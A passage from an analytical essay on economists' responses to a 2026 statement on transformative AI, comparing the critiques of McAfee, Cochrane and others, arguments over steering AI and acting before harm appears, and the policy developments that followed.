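Andrew McAfee of MIT was a more reluctant critic. He has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years and founded a company with him. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he explains that he wanted to want to sign. He thinks the economic transformation is between likely and certain, though he doesn't expect it by 2030. He was annoyed that the statement puts job losses before higher living standards. He fears economists will lose the public argument about technology, as they have already lost the one about free trade.

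McAfee mainly objects to what he calls "upstream governance", which means building rules before anyone knows what the effects will be. He argues that AI's effects might be mild, that existing institutions might cope with them, and that new rules might be bad. He cites the 2023 letter that called for a pause in training large AI models and wonders how many of its signatories still think a pause would have been a good idea.

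McAfee then rewrote the statement to say that AI "is likely to" become radically more powerful and "will" bring major gains in living standards, along with harms and disruptions. He still called on leaders to act now, but by working to understand TAI and building the capabilities to respond quickly. Anyone signing his version would have to accept stronger claims about AI than the original makes.

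John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, was the angriest of the three. In a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, he said he was a little embarrassed for his fellow economists. Before proposing regulation, economists are supposed to identify a market failure, show that a rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. In his view, the signatories had done none of this. His dispute with Acemoglu predates the statement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes an earlier essay in which Cochrane used Acemoglu's warnings as an example of the thinking he opposes.

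Cochrane expects that steering AI would lead either to politicians protecting whoever stands to lose or to a regulator using its power to approve models for censorship, starting by asking each model who really won the 2020 election. He suspects that AI companies welcome rules because they have spent enormous sums on models that rivals could soon overtake. He cites nuclear power and genetically modified crops as precedents, which he says governments held back for a generation over vague fears.

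Cochrane asks for a market failure, and his criticism of the text is fair on this point because the organizers named none. Losing a job to a cheaper competitor doesn't count as one in economics, however painful it is. One candidate comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which firms adopt a risky technology too quickly because they don't bear all the harm it might do.

Cochrane is less convincing about research. He mocks "act now to understand" because economists already write an enormous number of papers on AI, but most of those papers are about AI much like today's.

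Other critics disagreed with the signatories less than their tone suggested. In *This is something*, David Henderson agreed with the statement's first two claims and objected mostly to the word "steer", which sounded to him like government control. He was disappointed that Tyler Cowen had signed and more disappointed that Alex Tabarrok had, because he considers Tabarrok friendlier to free markets. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, republished Smith's essay and called its main objection fair, but wasn't sure he would have refused to sign if asked.

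The political scientist Dave Karpf dismissed the statement as an empty request for research funding. He thought its real function was publicity, because AI companies need a steady supply of stories about the speed and scale of change, and a list of laureates under an alarming title makes a good one. He may be right about how newspapers used it. But he also asks what academic economist would disagree with the text, and he omits from his summary the clause about steering, which Cochrane, Henderson and Smith disagreed with.

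### Whether anyone can steer AI

Smith's argument is strongest against letting officials pick which inventions to encourage. A board charged with discouraging AI that replaces workers would probably have followed the best expert advice of the time and wrongly blocked software for reading scans. Even if a board classified an invention correctly, the classification might be wrong a few years later, because in the task-based model the same technology can first make workers more valuable and later replace them.

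Other kinds of steering, such as taxing labor and software at the same rate or limiting mergers between AI companies, don't require anyone to predict an invention's effects. Suppose a firm can hire a clerk for $50,000 or lease software that does her job for $55,000. If the tax on hiring is 25 percent and the tax on software is 5 percent, the clerk costs the firm $62,500 and the software $57,750, so the firm automates the job even though the software is more expensive before tax. If the government cuts the tax on hiring to 5 percent, the clerk costs $52,500 and the firm keeps her.

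This defense is incomplete because equal taxes would remove a bias toward automation but would not favor AI that complements workers, which is what Acemoglu and Kurz want. Favoring such AI would require somebody to decide which products qualify for support, so Smith's question about who decides still applies. Acemoglu's research tool, for example, would help a nurse or an electrician make better decisions, but it might also let a clinic manage with fewer specialists.

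The steering clause is also hard to reconcile with the transformative AI mentioned in the rest of the sentence. If AI can do every task people are paid for, there is no human task left for it to complement. Steering it toward complementing people would mean not building it, or not letting it do some of the work it could do. Acemoglu would be content with that, since he thinks pursuing AGI is the wrong goal. Korinek works for a company that is pursuing very capable AI, and much of his research is about sharing the gains once it exists. Both could sign the sentence because it leaves open whether the aim is to prevent full automation or to prepare for it.

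### Whether to wait for the harm

Korinek had in effect already answered McAfee in the official announcement. He argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt but AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Agrawal added that whether AI raises living standards or concentrates wealth depends on how people redesign their institutions now. The reason given by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had less to do with timing. In the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026), he wanted "collective, democratic choices" instead of market forces that might leave most people behind.

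Waiting works less well the faster the harm grows while a government reacts. Suppose officials notice a problem when AI has displaced 2 percent of workers, and need two years to pass a law. If the displaced share doubles every five years, it will be 2.6 percent when the law takes effect, and waiting will have done little harm. If it doubles every nine and a half months, the pace at which AI spreads through work in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it will be about 11.5 percent.

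So far the evidence favors McAfee. Carollo and colleagues, who are Federal Reserve staff, judge AI's effects on the American labor market to be small and somewhat mixed. But these findings are weak evidence of how much warning a government would get, and Smith relies too heavily on the same kind of data. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time before they fall, so AI could complement workers today whether wages later fall or keep rising.

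Korinek shows that a government may need to act before it is certain, but not which action is worth taking. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* objects that politicians will hear only the urgency. The European Union's data protection law of 2016 dealt with technology that people understood well, and it still increased the market power of large companies. Opinion about which AI companies would dominate had changed several times in the six weeks before the statement, so a rule designed for one of those weeks might not have suited the next.

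The best early measures are therefore ones that do little harm if AI disappoints. Congress could pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits whenever a measure of long-term joblessness crosses a threshold. If the job losses never came, the law would cost almost nothing. In his own letter, McAfee asks for the capability to respond quickly, and a law like this would provide it, although Congress would have to write it before the harm appeared. One reader replied that he doubted Congress would otherwise respond quickly, since in well over a decade it had done nothing about the harm social media does to children.

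Cochrane would object even to some of these measures. He fears that laws protecting existing jobs make firms reluctant to hire, which hurts most when many people need new work. That is a good argument against making dismissal expensive, but not against paying people who have already lost their jobs or collecting better data on who they are. Cochrane also says that in the long run we should worry about wages rather than the number of jobs, and most models of full automation support him. By that standard, the organizers were wrong to put job losses first.

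### Three questions in one statement

The statement combines three separate questions: whether to study TAI, whether it is near and whether to intervene. The table shows the economists' positions on each.

| | Signed | Study TAI? | Is it near? | Intervene now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | Yes | Yes | Possibly within a few years | Yes, build institutions in advance |
| Brynjolfsson | Yes | Yes | AI is outpacing economists' understanding of it | Yes, guide AI toward complementing people |
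| Agrawal | Yes | Yes | Gives no date | Yes, redesign institutions |
| Cunningham | Yes | Yes | More than a 10 percent chance within ten years | Yes, but stresses research |
| Acemoglu | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, redirect AI |
| DeLong | Not asked | Yes | Probably 30 years, perhaps 10 | Only after thought and rough consensus |
| McAfee | No | Yes | Large effects, but not by 2030 | No, prepare to respond |
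| Henderson | No | No objection | Accepts that it may be | No |
| Smith | No | No objection | Sees no sign of it in jobs | Only on security |
| Cochrane | No | Enough research already | Doubts growth of 10 or 15 percent | No, wait for actual harm |

Korinek and Acemoglu both signed the statement. Cole reports that Korinek warned fully automated AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, while Acemoglu expects nothing of the kind. McAfee did not sign, although he is more confident than Acemoglu that AI will transform the economy. Readers can therefore infer very little from a signature about when someone expects TAI. Signing is a better indicator of whether that person trusts governments to shape a technology, though Cowen and Tabarrok are exceptions.

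The three answers also depend on each other less than the order of the claims suggests. Only the case for studying TAI now depends heavily on when it arrives. Acemoglu's case for redirecting AI would stand even if AI stopped improving, because he thinks companies already build too much software that replaces people. Someone could be sure that TAI will arrive in five years and still agree with Cochrane that governments would make the transition worse.

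DeLong found "act now to understand" self-contradictory, and wanted thought first, then a rough consensus, then action. He also objected to the comparison with the Industrial Revolution because, by his account, economies have repeatedly gone through upheavals of that size since then, each taking about 30 years. He worries about a fast version of what happened to hand weavers between 1775 and 1850, when machines made the same cloth for less and the weavers' pay collapsed.

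### What followed by December 2026

The second statement that Smith worried about seems not to have appeared by early December, and nobody seems to have set up a new research fund tied to the first. The organizers and their colleagues mostly continued work they had already begun. The NBER volume came out in September, the same month Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios for 2030 and thanked Acemoglu, Cunningham and David Autor for comments on an earlier version. Autor co-directs an MIT research center with Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and all three had signed the first statement, according to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

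Politicians had begun responding to AI before the economists' statement. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centers in March, and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a tax on tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to look for early signs of job losses and to consider subsidized employment and worker-owned companies. Cochrane called these 1930s solutions in search of a new problem. The critics who feared that a vague call would inspire bad policies have little evidence for this, because most of the policies they dislike had already been proposed.

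House Democrats held a listening session on AI the day after the statement came out, with jobs on the agenda. But senior Democrats told Guggenheim privately that drafting a bill on advanced AI before the new Congress in 2027 would achieve little. In August, Acemoglu agreed that American policy was "not going to change radically for two years". Two years is much of the time Korinek thinks societies may have for adapting.
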